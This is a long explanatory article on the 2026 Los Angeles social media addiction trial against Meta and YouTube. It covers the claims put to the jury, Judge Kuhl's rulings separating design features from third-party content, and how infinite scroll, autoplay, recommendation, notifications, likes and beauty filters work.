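# The 2026 Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube: the design features at issue and the evidence the jury heard

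## The lawsuit and the questions put to the jury

*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* was a civil trial in Los Angeles County Superior Court in early 2026. The jurors had to decide whether Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had designed or run their apps carelessly, and whether that carelessness had harmed a young woman who grew up using both. It was the first case about social media addiction in the United States to reach a jury. On March 25, 2026, the jurors answered yes to every question about both companies, voting ten to two according to Good Morning America. They awarded the woman $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70%.

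### The plaintiff and the companies she sued

K.G.M., whom lawyers and reporters also called Kaley, is from Chico, California. She was 17 when she and her mother sued in July 2023, and 20 when she testified. Their filing, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Complaint*, combined her claims with those of six other young people. It alleges that she began using social media at 10, although her mother had forbidden it and tried to block it with software. The harms it alleges are dependency on the apps, anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which a person fixates on flaws in their appearance that others barely notice.

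In 2023 K.G.M.'s claims covered Meta, Snap (the maker of Snapchat) and TikTok. Only some of the other young people in the same complaint sued YouTube. By November 2025 Google, YouTube's owner, was also defending against her claims. Snap settled by January 22, 2026, and TikTok followed in the last days before jury selection, both for undisclosed sums. Daily Journal's *Meta, Google face jury selection in first social media bellwether trial* (2026) described Meta and Google as the only defendants left.

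Reports disagree about how old K.G.M. was when she joined Instagram. Accounts of her testimony give her age as 9. California Insider's *Young Plaintiff Testifies in Landmark Trial* says she joined YouTube at 6 and was "sneaking" Instagram at 9. Duffy and Delouya, writing for CNN, report that she posted her first YouTube video at 8 and downloaded Instagram a year later. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), an NPR story from the day of the verdict, gives her age as 11 and attributes the figure to K.G.M. without saying where she gave it. The age of 9 is better supported because it comes from detailed reports of her testimony. At either age, she was below Instagram's minimum of 13.

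Mark Lanier, a Houston trial lawyer, was lead counsel for K.G.M. and told the jury in his opening statement that the case was about "addicting the brains of children." Paul Schmidt was lead counsel for Meta, which mainly argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a painful childhood. Luis Li was lead counsel for YouTube, which denied being a social media company.

### A test case among thousands

California courts can assign similar lawsuits from different counties to a single judge through a Judicial Council Coordinated Proceeding. Judge Carolyn Kuhl presides over the one for social media, number 5255, which dates from October 2022. A 300-page master complaint sets out the plaintiffs' shared allegations, and each plaintiff or family adds a short form with their own facts. Kuhl can then rule once on a legal argument that would otherwise come up in every case.

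She cannot resolve every case at once, though, because each plaintiff has a different history. Courts therefore use bellwether trials, test cases tried first to show how similar lawsuits may fare. The law firm Beasley Allen's *Steps Forward in Social Media Litigation* describes a pool of 10 to 12 cases, drawn at random from categories that the parties and the court had set. K.G.M. was one of three plaintiffs chosen from the pool for the first trials, and her case was the first to go ahead. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny* reports that another, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap and then dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection.

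A bellwether verdict does not bind the other plaintiffs or the companies in later trials, but it gives both sides an estimate of what similar claims are worth and a chance to test their arguments. In *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, the law professor Eric Goldman called this verdict "just one datapoint" and expected lawyers on both sides to rework their presentations for the next trial.

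How many cases depend on such tests is harder to pin down than it should be, because writers count different things at different dates:

- Before the trial, in an undated post, Beasley Allen listed 622 personal-injury cases, 546 from school districts and 2 from local governments in the California proceeding. That fits the "more than 1,000" that Calvert (2026), in *High Stakes as Country's First Social Media Addiction Trial Nears*, gave in January 2026.
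- On the day of the verdict NPR wrote of about 2,000 other lawsuits by parents and school districts, without separating state from federal court.
- In June 2026 Drecksler (2026), in *Meta and Google lose their bid for a new trial*, relayed a Reuters count of more than 3,300 cases in California state court.

A separate federal proceeding in Oakland had more than 2,200 plaintiffs in April 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation*. Most confusion about the number of plaintiffs comes from mixing up this figure with the California counts. Adding it to one of those counts gives a rough national total.

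The main dates in K.G.M.'s own case are these:

- July 25, 2023: K.G.M. and her mother sue.
- October 13, 2023: Kuhl lets the negligence claims in the coordinated cases go ahead and dismisses the product-liability claims.
- September 22, 2025: Kuhl rules that jurors may hear most of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses, as Clough (2025), in *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm*, reported.
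- November 5, 2025: Kuhl refuses to decide K.G.M.'s case without a jury.
- January 27, 2026: jury selection begins.
- February 9: Lanier opens the case.
- February 18: Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testifies.
- February 26: K.G.M. testifies.
- March 25: the jury returns its verdict.

### The claims that reached the jury

The 2023 complaint had ten counts, among them strict product liability, fraudulent concealment, and sex and age discrimination. Only negligence and negligent failure to warn remained by the time of trial. In October 2023 Kuhl wrote that product liability was "created in a different era to solve different problems", as Carrier Management (2023) reported, and she doubted that it suited something intangible. Because that claim was gone, the jurors were not asked whether the apps were defective, although news reports often say they found them so. Under the negligence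 standard, they had to decide whether the companies used the care that a reasonable company would have used in the same circumstances.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, also limited the case. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, which generally shields platforms from liability for the videos, photos, comments and messages that users make. Meta and Google argued that K.G.M.'s suit was trying to get around the law. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), they also argued that choosing how to arrange other people's posts is a protected editorial decision. Kuhl let the case proceed on the apps' design features, which the companies themselves had built.

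She gave the jurors the same limit in her instructions, which Calvert (2026) quotes in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*. A company was not liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. or for letting such content appear. It was liable only for harm from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of its platform. Testimony about an upsetting video was therefore not, by itself, a reason to find a company liable.

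### Negligence and its effect on K.G.M.

The jurors completed one form per company. The first question on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) reads: "Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?" Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) has the same seven questions with the name changed. Kuhl told jurors to decide each company's liability independently.

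"Design" covers features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading items as the user swipes so that the feed never ends, and autoplay, which starts the next video without the user choosing it. "Operation" is broader and can include how a company runs the service day to day, including how hard it tries to keep young children out. Whether a company took reasonable care depends on what it knew about a risk, what else it could have done, and why it chose as it did. Internal research, emails and executives' testimony are therefore the natural evidence on this question. They have to be read with some caution, because an employee's worried message proves that someone raised a concern but doesn't by itself prove that the company's eventual decision was unreasonable.

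A yes to this question covers the whole app, so the form doesn't show whether the jurors blamed infinite scroll, notifications, beauty filters, weak age checks or some combination. Before trial, Meta asked for separate rulings on 20 different injuries, features or warnings. Kuhl refused in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), because California procedure allows such a ruling only where it disposes of an entire claim.

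Next the jurors had to decide whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." This is California's test of causation. The negligence must have contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way, but it need not have been the only cause or even the largest. People easily overlook this point, according to an attorney's analysis of the verdict (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

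During the trial, Meta described the jury's task differently. Its spokesperson said in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* that the jury had only to decide "if those struggles would have existed without Instagram." That is relevant because California courts do not generally count conduct as a substantial factor when exactly the same harm would have happened anyway. But the question on the form was slightly different. A girl who would have been depressed without Instagram may still have become more depressed because of it. Kuhl had addressed this point earlier, when TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that K.G.M. was already unwell before she used its app. Kuhl left it to the jury to decide whether later use had "contributed to or increased such harms."

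The case required proof of both general and specific causation. General causation is whether something can cause a type of harm in people at all, and the jury needed experts and published studies to judge that. Specific causation is whether it caused that harm in K.G.M., which depends on her medical and therapy records, her family history, the logs of her use, and her own account. A study of thousands of teenagers cannot establish what happened to one of them. Even if records show that a girl spent long nights on her phone, they don't establish whether a design feature or a friend's messages kept her there.

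### Failure to warn

The other claim, that the company should have warned people about its app, took up five of the seven questions. Jurors had to consider it even if they found no negligence in the app's design or operation. For the claim to succeed, they had to answer yes to all five questions.

| What the jurors had to find | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The company knew, or reasonably should have known, that the app was dangerous or likely to be so when a minor used it in a foreseeable way | Internal studies, employees' messages, outside research available at the time, figures on child users |
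| It knew, or reasonably should have known, that users would not realize the danger | What parents and children understood, press coverage, the company's public statements |
| It did not adequately warn of the danger | The notices, terms of service and safety information that the app actually displayed |
| A reasonable platform designer or operator would have warned, or explained safe use | Expert opinion on warnings, the practice of comparable companies |
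| The lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. | Testimony about what she and her mother would have done with one |

The words "should have known" at the top of the table made the plaintiff's case easier to prove. Lanier did not need a document in which an executive admitted the danger if he could show that a reasonable company in Meta's position would have found it.

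The last step is hard to judge because it concerns something that never happened. K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service, and the companies argued that no warning would have changed her behavior. But her mother had testified before trial that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the harms. Such testimony comes after the injury and from someone with an interest in the result, so its weight depends largely on whether the jurors believe the witness. A warning could also have led the mother to act even if her daughter had ignored it.

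### Shares of responsibility and punitive damages

Jurors who found that either company's negligence or failure to warn had harmed K.G.M. moved on to Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*. They first set a sum to compensate her, based on medical and personal evidence of how badly she had suffered, for how long, and what treatment she might need.

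The jurors then divided responsibility between the two companies by percentage. The form has lines for Meta and YouTube, which must total 100%, but none for K.G.M., her family, TikTok or Snap. Meta's 70% is therefore its share of what the two companies owe, not an estimate of how much of her depression came from Instagram. The jury could have chosen the same number even if it believed that most of her suffering began at home. Evidence relevant to the division includes how much she used each app and how each company had behaved.

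Finally, for each company, the jurors had to decide whether K.G.M. had proved "malice, oppression, or fraud" by "clear and convincing evidence." A yes would allow punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The two sides argued the amount separately. Clear and convincing evidence must make a claim highly probable, while negligence only has to be more likely true than not. Under California's Civil Code, malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, even if the defendant did not wish to hurt anyone. For a corporation, the Code also requires that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. A junior researcher's memo can help show that a company should have known of a danger, but for punitive damages the useful evidence is what shows whether the memo reached someone in charge and what that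 person then did.

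## The design features her lawyers attacked and how they work

K.G.M.'s case rested mostly on six features: infinite scroll, autoplay, algorithmic recommendation, push notifications, likes and similar feedback, and beauty filters. These are also the features for which Kuhl had ruled that the companies could be liable, according to Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury*. Most large social apps have nearly all of them, and each has an everyday use that doesn't depend on anyone getting hooked. Her lawyers argued that some remove the moments when a child would naturally stop, while others give the child reasons to come back.

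Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and YouTube's vice president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, testified that they build their apps to be valuable to users, not addictive, California Insider reported. Li told the jury that users could switch off or adjust every YouTube feature Lanier had challenged (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Google lawyer on YouTube*). That is a better answer for adults than for young children, who may never open the settings menu and would then keep the company's default settings.

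### Infinite scroll

With infinite scroll, the app downloads posts in batches and requests the next batch before the user reaches the end of the current one. New posts appear below the old ones without the user pressing a button, and the swipe that dismisses one post brings up the next. Older websites split long lists into pages, and readers had to click to see the next page.

Instagram's main feed has loaded continuously since the app's early years. YouTube's closest equivalent is Shorts, a feed of short vertical videos that reached the United States in 2021, when K.G.M. was about 15. Her lawyers therefore emphasized infinite scroll more against Instagram than against YouTube. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl noted K.G.M.'s pretrial testimony that infinite scroll had harmed her. Meta did not dispute that she had given this testimony. A child psychiatrist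 told the jury that YouTube's infinite scroll and autoplay were also linked to K.G.M.'s compulsive use, according to *YouTube was 'gateway' to adolescent's social media addiction, psychiatrist tells Calif. court* (Dinzeo, 2026).

Li answered with her usage data, which showed that she had spent an average of 1 minute and 14 seconds a day on Shorts, or about seven and a half hours a year. That average is so low that Shorts can hardly have taken up much of her time in the years it covers, though it could hide a few long sessions.

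Infinite scroll spares users the wait for a page to load, but it also keeps them in the app for longer. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader who testified for K.G.M., says that infinite scroll and autoplay "were designed to increase the amount of time spent". In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, he recalls that Instagram once showed users a message saying they were "all caught up". The company later placed suggested posts at the bottom of the feed, which let people keep scrolling. A person's friends post only so much in a day, so the feed needs recommended posts from strangers to be practically endless.

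### Autoplay

When a YouTube video finishes with autoplay on, the player displays the next title, counts down a few seconds and starts it. A viewer who wants to stop has to cancel, pause or close the app. With autoplay off, nothing else plays until the viewer picks another video. Anna Lembke, the Stanford psychiatrist who testified for K.G.M. about addiction, wrote in her pretrial report that with autoplay "the user has to do work to stop using" (*Expert Report of Anna Lembke*, 2025). Instagram's version of autoplay starts videos as they come into view. Lembke quotes a Facebook user who told the company's researchers, "when I realize it, I'm already watching."

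K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked autoplay mainly in their case against YouTube. K.G.M. had said in pretrial testimony that autoplay contributed to her addiction. Her lawyers also had a YouTube slide from March 2013. *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026), submitted to a Senate committee by Mark Lanier's daughter, who tried the case with him, reproduces the slide. It lists autoplay as a way to get more people to visit daily and watch for longer each time, along with queueing, which lets viewers line up videos in advance, and resume, which returns them to an unfinished video.

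The timing of autoplay's release helped YouTube, though. Li said in his closing argument that K.G.M. had used YouTube most when she was 8, before autoplay and many other features existed. "You can't get addicted on something that didn't exist," he told the jury. The dates fit his account, since YouTube introduced autoplay widely in 2015 and K.G.M. had turned 9 by then. The 2013 slide is evidence of what YouTube wanted from autoplay, but it doesn't show that she was already using it at 8. Li's argument doesn't cover her later years on the app.

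Autoplay suits music or a lesson split across several videos. It also resembles television, where one program follows another without the viewer doing anything. YouTube often compared itself to television during the trial, according to PBS.

### Algorithmic recommendation

Both apps hold far more material than anyone could look at, so their software has to choose. A recommendation system generally works in a loop:

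1. It gathers candidates, such as new posts from accounts the user follows and videos that similar users watched.
2. For each candidate, it uses the person's past behavior to estimate how likely she is to watch, like, comment on or share it.
3. It combines those estimates into a single score and puts the highest scores first.
4. It records what she does next, including how long she pauses on a post, and uses that for the next round.

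The third step is where a company's priorities come in. In a simplified form, the score might be:

score = (value of a like × chance of a like) + expected seconds of viewing

A hypothetical example shows how the company's weighting of likes can change which of two posts a girl sees first. A friend's holiday photo has a 40% chance of getting a like from her and will hold her attention for 5 seconds. A stranger's makeup video has a 10% chance of getting a like and will hold her attention for 30 seconds. If the company values a like as much as 100 seconds of viewing, the photo scores 45 and the video 40, so the photo comes first. If it values a like as much as 20 seconds, the photo scores 13 and the video 32, so the video comes first.

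Real systems combine many more predictions, and outsiders rarely know the weights. In a Meta group chat from October 2023, a trial exhibit that Rachel Lanier also reproduced, an employee wrote that the core algorithm was "literally just mathematically optimizing for vpvs and sessions" for teenagers as for everyone else. "Vpvs" are viewport views, or the number of times a post appears on someone's screen, and sessions are visits to the app. The message is an informal summary, not a technical specification, but it describes a system designed to increase use.

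K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked YouTube's video recommendations and Instagram's ranking of posts. YouTube has recommended videos for most of its history, while Instagram showed the newest posts first until it began ranking them in 2016. Turning ranking off has drawbacks, because the newest post is often not the one a user would most like to see. Fortune (2026) made this point during a later trial, writing that "simply ripping out the algorithm isn't necessarily the answer." Recommendation is also the feature hardest to separate from third-party content, because all it does is select what other people have made.

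### Push notifications

A notification usually starts with an event, such as a friend liking a photo, someone replying to a comment, or an account posting a new video. The company's software then selects which events to turn into alerts and when to send them. The phone buzzes or lights up, and the app's icon may show a red dot. Tapping the alert opens the app, with the feed a swipe or two away.

K.G.M. testified that notifications from either Instagram or YouTube gave her a "rush" and that she went to the bathroom during school to check them, which she still does (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial*). Notifications also drew her back to the apps in the middle of the night. Lembke compares them to the bell in Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. After a sound has come before a reward often enough, the sound alone triggers the desire for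 it.

Many people want to know at once when a friend has written to them, and without notifications they would have to keep opening the app to check. The dispute is over the alerts that nobody would mind losing. Béjar says that the company chose notifications "for the rate at which they bring people back into the app", which is a different test from whether the user needed the information. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), which covers a trial later that year, reports that he called Instagram's option to mute notifications ineffective because it is off by default.

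Lembke's report cites a 2019 study by Facebook researchers, who surveyed 20,000 American users and matched their answers to records of their activity on the site. People who reported problematic use, meaning use they struggled to control and that interfered with their lives, received 27.4% more notifications than others and responded to a larger share of them. This does not establish that the notifications caused the problem, because the same people also sent 62.7% more messages, and people who send more messages tend to get more replies.

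### Likes and other social feedback

Tapping the heart under an Instagram post adds one to a public count, shows the person who posted it that someone approved, and gives the ranking system another piece of data. Comments, shares and follower numbers work in much the same way. Instagram has had likes since it launched in 2010, and YouTube introduced its thumbs-up button the same year.

In his opening, Lanier said, "For a teenager, social validation is survival" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Landmark trial accusing tech giants of harming children*). He accused the companies of building a feature around that craving. K.G.M. told the jury that she set up extra accounts to like her own posts and got more likes through a service where users approved strangers' photos in exchange for approval of theirs. "It made me look popular," she said. Not being able to see who had liked her posts sent her "into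 a panic".

A like lets people respond without writing anything and helps video makers learn which videos people enjoyed. YouTube told the jury that it lacked Instagram's social validation features, and people do often use YouTube to watch without posting. But K.G.M. had posted 284 videos before she finished elementary school, according to Lanier. In one of them, she said she had cried "tears of joy" at passing 100 subscribers. Before trial, Google asked Kuhl to remove the likes and comments on K.G.M.'s videos from the case, among other things.

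### Beauty filters

An appearance-altering filter first finds the face in the camera image and marks points on it, such as at the corners of the eyes and along the jaw. It then moves those points, perhaps to narrow the nose or enlarge the eyes, and smooths or recolors the skin between them. A modern phone repeats this many times a second, so the user sees the altered face live, before taking a picture.

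K.G.M.'s lawyers made their case about beauty filters against Instagram alone. They unrolled a banner nearly 35 feet long with photos she had posted, and she testified that "almost all" of them had a filter. She said she had not had the negative feelings associated with her body dysmorphia before she began using social media and filters. California Insider reports that she used beauty filters immediately after joining Instagram. But while Instagram offered simple color filters from the start, it did not add face-altering effects until 2017, when she was 11. If she did join at 9, the first filters she used were probably color filters or came from another app.

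Filters are one more way of editing a picture, and most people use them for fun, to try on makeup or dog ears. Meta banned effects that imitate cosmetic surgery in October 2019, then lifted the ban after an internal debate. Unlike the other five features, a filter doesn't in itself extend a session or bring anyone back to the app. The alleged harm comes directly from a girl comparing her own face with an improved version of it and thinking her real face looks worse.

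### The nine features Lembke named

Lembke told the jury that nine features of Instagram and YouTube could addict young users. Swift (2026), in *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial*, listed the algorithms and eight others, including infinite scroll. Fox Business' *Stanford psychiatrist testifies in California trial* lists five more from her testimony about Instagram: notifications, stories that vanish after 24 hours, filters, ineffective age checks, and parental controls that even educated parents find too complicated. Her pretrial report adds autoplay and likes. This list of nine is pieced together from these sources, and Lembke may have divided the features differently in court.

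| Feature | Pressed against | What connects it to the app |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Both | Lembke blamed the algorithms of both apps |
| Infinite scroll | Both, mainly Instagram | K.G.M.'s testimony on Instagram; a psychiatrist's on YouTube |
| Autoplay | Both, mainly YouTube | K.G.M.'s pretrial testimony on YouTube; Lembke's report on Meta |
| Notifications | Both | K.G.M. described a "rush" from each app's alerts |
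| Likes and comments | Both, mainly Instagram | K.G.M. sought likes on her photos and her videos |
| Beauty filters | Instagram | The banner of filtered photos |
| Disappearing stories | Instagram | Lembke said they make users afraid of missing something |
| Weak age checks | Both | K.G.M. picked a random age on YouTube; Instagram did not ask for her date of birth |
| Complicated parental controls | Instagram | Lembke's testimony |

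The last two are a different kind of feature from the rest. A weak age check isn't addictive in itself, but it lets a 9-year-old reach everything else on the list, so Lembke treats easy access as a separate risk factor in her report.

Other experts for the plaintiffs in the wider litigation grouped the features differently. Christakis (2026) groups features that drive use under five headings: likes and other metrics, recommendations, autoplay, infinite scroll and beauty filters. Cingel (2025), in *Expert Report of Drew P. Cingel*, uses eight, including location sharing. The number nine comes from one expert's way of dividing up software whose parts overlap, so it has no special scientific standing.

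### Variable reward and the "digital casino"

Lanier called the apps "digital casinos" in his opening statement to the jury, Tan and Kang reported in *Meta and YouTube created 'digital casinos,' lawyers argue in landmark trial* (2026). For a child like K.G.M., he said, the swipe "is a handle of a slot machine". The prize was mental stimulation instead of money, according to Legal Reader's *Landmark Social Media Addiction Lawsuit Moves to Trial* (2026).

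The comparison rests on variable reward, a reward that comes unpredictably. Psychologists have long known from experiments on animals and people that such rewards tend to keep a behavior going. If prizes come only now and then, a person can't tell whether they have stopped or the next one is still to come, whereas someone who had been getting a prize on every try would notice at once.

If one post in ten, at random, is something a girl really enjoys, the chance that 20 posts in a row will all be dull is 0.9^20, or about 12%. After those 20 posts, the chance that the next one will be good is still one in ten, so the dull run is no sign that she should give up, and another swipe takes almost no effort. Likes can work the same way, because she can't know whether the next check will turn up a new one.

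K.G.M.'s lawyers had a presentation on this mechanism by Tristan Harris, then a design ethicist at Google. Rachel Lanier dates it to 2015. In it, Harris listed "Intermittent Variable Rewards" among the human weaknesses that technology exploits, and called the results "attention casinos". He was warning his colleagues, so the slides don't show that YouTube's engineers deliberately designed the platform to work like a slot machine.

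The shared master complaint went further than Lanier's image, alleging that the apps "purposely withhold and release rewards" on a schedule tuned to each user's craving. Kuhl quoted the passage in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). This is a much stronger claim than saying that rewards are unpredictable. Other people's posts vary in quality and friends press "like" whenever they happen to look, so a feed can be unpredictable without anyone withholding anything. A ranking system that puts the most promising posts first may even reduce the number of dull posts between good ones.

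The slot machine comparison fits swiping and checking likes best, because both are quick, repeatable actions with an uncertain result and no built-in end. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the comparison is too mild. He told Scientific American to imagine a slot machine that knew a player's favorite games, "buzzed in your pocket" when friends started playing, and spun again automatically unless the player opted out.

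The gambling comparison fits autoplay poorly, because variable reward strengthens something a person does, and autoplay doesn't require the user to do anything. The online-safety advocate Larry Magid gave Fortune a better comparison for autoplay, a grocery store that delivers more chocolate whenever it notices the supply is low. Beauty filters also have little to do with gambling.

Using an app also differs from gambling in what a person can lose and gain. A gambler can lose the rent money, while an app user loses time and perhaps sleep, which can be serious for a child. A feed can also offer something worthwhile besides suspense. YouTube's lawyers said the site had given K.G.M. an outlet for her creativity and her interest in video editing.

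Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) objects to treating the features as harmful in themselves. It argues that nobody would get addicted to an Instagram with the same scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications if every post were a video of paint drying. That is surely right, and it shows that the features need attractive content to have any effect, but they may still have an effect when the content is attractive. Similarly, nobody would keep playing a slot machine that never paid out, yet the timing of payouts influences how long people play. The thought experiment better illustrates how hard it is to separate the effects of the features from those of the content.

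The 2019 Facebook study is harder to reconcile with Lanier's slot machine image. Users who reported problematic use spent proportionally less of their time in the main feed than others did, and more of it looking at profiles and sending messages. Lembke reads this as evidence that contact with other people makes the site so rewarding. That may well be true, but then swiping matters less than the image suggests. The study covered Facebook before short-video feeds became common there, so it can't settle how a teenager uses Instagram.

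### One session, from the notification to the end

The features are easier to understand in sequence. The following session is invented, but its outline comes from K.G.M.'s testimony that notifications caught her interest at night and that scrolling or autoplay then kept her online for hours. Another user might read the first alert and put the phone down.

1. At 11:40 p.m. a 12-year-old has finished with Instagram for the day. Her phone buzzes: someone has liked her photo. She had already stopped, and the notification gives her a reason to return.
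2. She opens the app and finds that the like came from a cousin, not from the classmate she was hoping for. The count has gone from 14 to 15. Because the classmate may still turn up, she now has a reason to check again later.
3. She goes to the feed. If it showed the newest posts first, she might recognize what she had seen an hour earlier and leave. The ranking system puts a post she hasn't seen at the top, and that stopping point disappears.
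4. After ten minutes she has seen everything new from her friends. Suggested posts from strangers follow without a break. Infinite scroll has removed the end of the list, and recommendation has filled the space.
5. One of the suggestions is a video, which starts before she has decided to watch it. If she were on YouTube, the next one would begin when it finished. Autoplay takes away the pause in which she would have had to choose.
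6. A friend's story will vanish by morning, so she watches it now. She takes a selfie in reply, doesn't like her face, applies a filter and posts the result. The filter hasn't kept her in the app for more than a minute, but the new photo can collect likes.
7. At 12:55 a.m. her mother comes in and takes the phone. In the whole session, nothing on the screen has suggested that she was finished. While she sleeps, two people like the selfie, and the alerts are waiting when she gets the phone back.

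## How the judge separated design from content

Nearly everything the girl in that session looked at came from other people, such as a cousin's like, a friend's story or a stranger's video. Section 230 generally protects Meta from liability for such material, so K.G.M.'s lawyers had to blame the way the apps delivered posts without blaming the posts themselves. In four main orders between October 2023 and November 2025, Kuhl set the limits of that argument. Under her rule, a company can be liable for a feature that allegedly harms children regardless of what they watch, but not for publishing, recommending or failing to remove someone else's post.

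### October 2023: features that could support a claim

The companies first asked Kuhl to throw out the shared master complaint before anyone had presented evidence. At that stage, a California judge assumes that the allegations are true, and a claim survives if any one theory behind it is legally sound. Kuhl therefore needed only one theory of negligence that did not depend on the companies' role as publishers to let the claim proceed in the Los Angeles Superior Court order of October 13, 2023.

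Her main precedent was *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Snapchat had a "Speed Filter" that printed a user's real speed over a photo or video, and many users suspected the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles per hour. Two boys died in a crash minutes after one of them had used it. The Ninth Circuit let their parents sue because Snap, as the designer of a product, had a duty it could have met without altering anything its users posted.

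Kuhl applied the same reasoning to continuous scrolling, autoplay, notifications sent at night, appearance-altering filters, and rewards that keep users checking the app. She also applied it to tools that help children hide their use from their parents, such as multiple and private accounts. According to the complaint, these features "addict and harm minor users" regardless of the posts they see. She noted that Congress had written Section 230 partly to give users and parents more control over what reaches them. She thought courts should be slow to extend the law to protect features that take that control away.

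The companies answered that people engage with posts, so without posts there would be no addiction. Lawyers call this a "but-for" argument, because the companies were saying that the harm would not have happened but for the content. Kuhl refused to make this the test of immunity. California courts had already rejected such a test, and the Ninth Circuit had observed in *Lemmon* that publishing is "a but-for cause of just about everything" Snap does. Under a but-for test, Snap would also have been immune from the claim over its Speed Filter.

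Kuhl focused on the duty the company had allegedly broken. One of the plaintiffs, a boy known as L.J.S., had allegedly lost sleep through constant, unsupervised use of Facebook and Instagram. He was viewing content, but his parents' complaint was about the company's conduct, which they said kept him online and kept them from supervising him. Kuhl accepted that a jury might well decide that it was the posts that had addicted the plaintiffs, but she left that question of fact for trial.

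### July 2024: features that could not

The companies then asked her to strike particular allegations from seven other young people's cases. Six involved sexual exploitation and one involved dangerous viral challenges, but Kuhl later referred back to the resulting Los Angeles Superior Court ruling of July 19, 2024 when she decided K.G.M.'s case. She held that Section 230 ruled out liability for:

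- failing to remove images of child sexual abuse, or to give users a good way to report them
- recommending harmful third-party content, such as challenge videos
- letting users send private or disappearing messages
- failing to verify ages
- making children's profiles public by default

Other features stayed in the case. A location tag, for example, is information that the company itself creates by tracking a phone. Kuhl reasoned that when an app suggests an adult stranger to a child as a "friend", the suggestion is the company's own speech, and the child has not searched for anyone. Payments and virtual gifts also stayed in, because sending money to a child is not publishing a post.

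Kuhl excluded recommendations because she had to follow a recent California appeals court decision, *Wozniak v. YouTube*, which held that Section 230 covered YouTube's recommendations of scam videos. But she cited separate opinions by three federal appeals judges who doubted that a company acts as a publisher when it actively recommends a post, and called their reasoning persuasive. The US Supreme Court had taken up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* but decided the case on other grounds.

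This ruling limited what K.G.M.'s lawyers could do with three items on Lembke's list. They could describe how a ranking system held K.G.M.'s attention, but they could not seek damages for Instagram's recommendation of a particular makeup video. Disappearing stories closely resemble the disappearing messages that Kuhl had excluded. Weak age checks could not be a ground for liability either, although Kuhl thought evidence about them might help explain why parental controls had failed to protect children from addiction. The jurors could therefore hear how easily a 9-year-old got past the checks, as background to another claim.

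### January 2025: the First Amendment

The companies' second defense was the First Amendment, which protects a company's own expression, including an editor's choice of what to print, while Section 230 concerns other people's speech. In 2023 Kuhl had answered with an older case's example of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, in which the paper and print may be a product but the poems are not. She thought endless scroll and the other design features were more like the paper. She also cited a 1975 California decision that held a radio station liable for a death after its contest sent listeners racing through city streets, even though the station had caused the danger by speaking.

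In July 2024 the US Supreme Court gave the companies a stronger argument. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate and arrange posts. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP quotes the passage that Meta relied on, which extends First Amendment protection to "compiling and curating others' speech". Meta argued that if a feed is a compilation, a court that penalizes how the feed presents posts is penalizing expression.

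Kuhl rejected this in a ruling on January 8, 2025. She wrote that an endless feed was unlike "how a publisher chooses to make a compilation of information" because the alleged harm came from how users interact with the app, whatever they are viewing. A programmer who removes the end of a feed makes no judgment about any post in it, unlike an editor who leaves a poem out of an anthology. The majority in *Moody* said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, which left some room for her view without endorsing it.

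The same ruling revived the failure-to-warn claim. Kuhl had dismissed an earlier version in March 2024 but let the plaintiffs add more facts. She then found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claim, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap face California failure-to-warn claims* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Company Novel Design Claims Can Proceed in L.A.* (2025) quotes her as explaining that under California law, anyone who creates a dangerous condition has "a duty to warn" the people it might injure. A company can meet that duty without removing or rearranging any posts.

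### November 2025: the rule applied to K.G.M.

Kuhl's earlier orders dealt mostly with allegations, but in Los Angeles Superior Court's *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al.* (2025), she had to decide whether K.G.M.'s own evidence justified a trial. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl replied that a feature may have "impelled a user to continue to consume content that proved harmful" and still have caused harm of its own. K.G.M.'s testimony about infinite scroll was enough to create a dispute for the jury.

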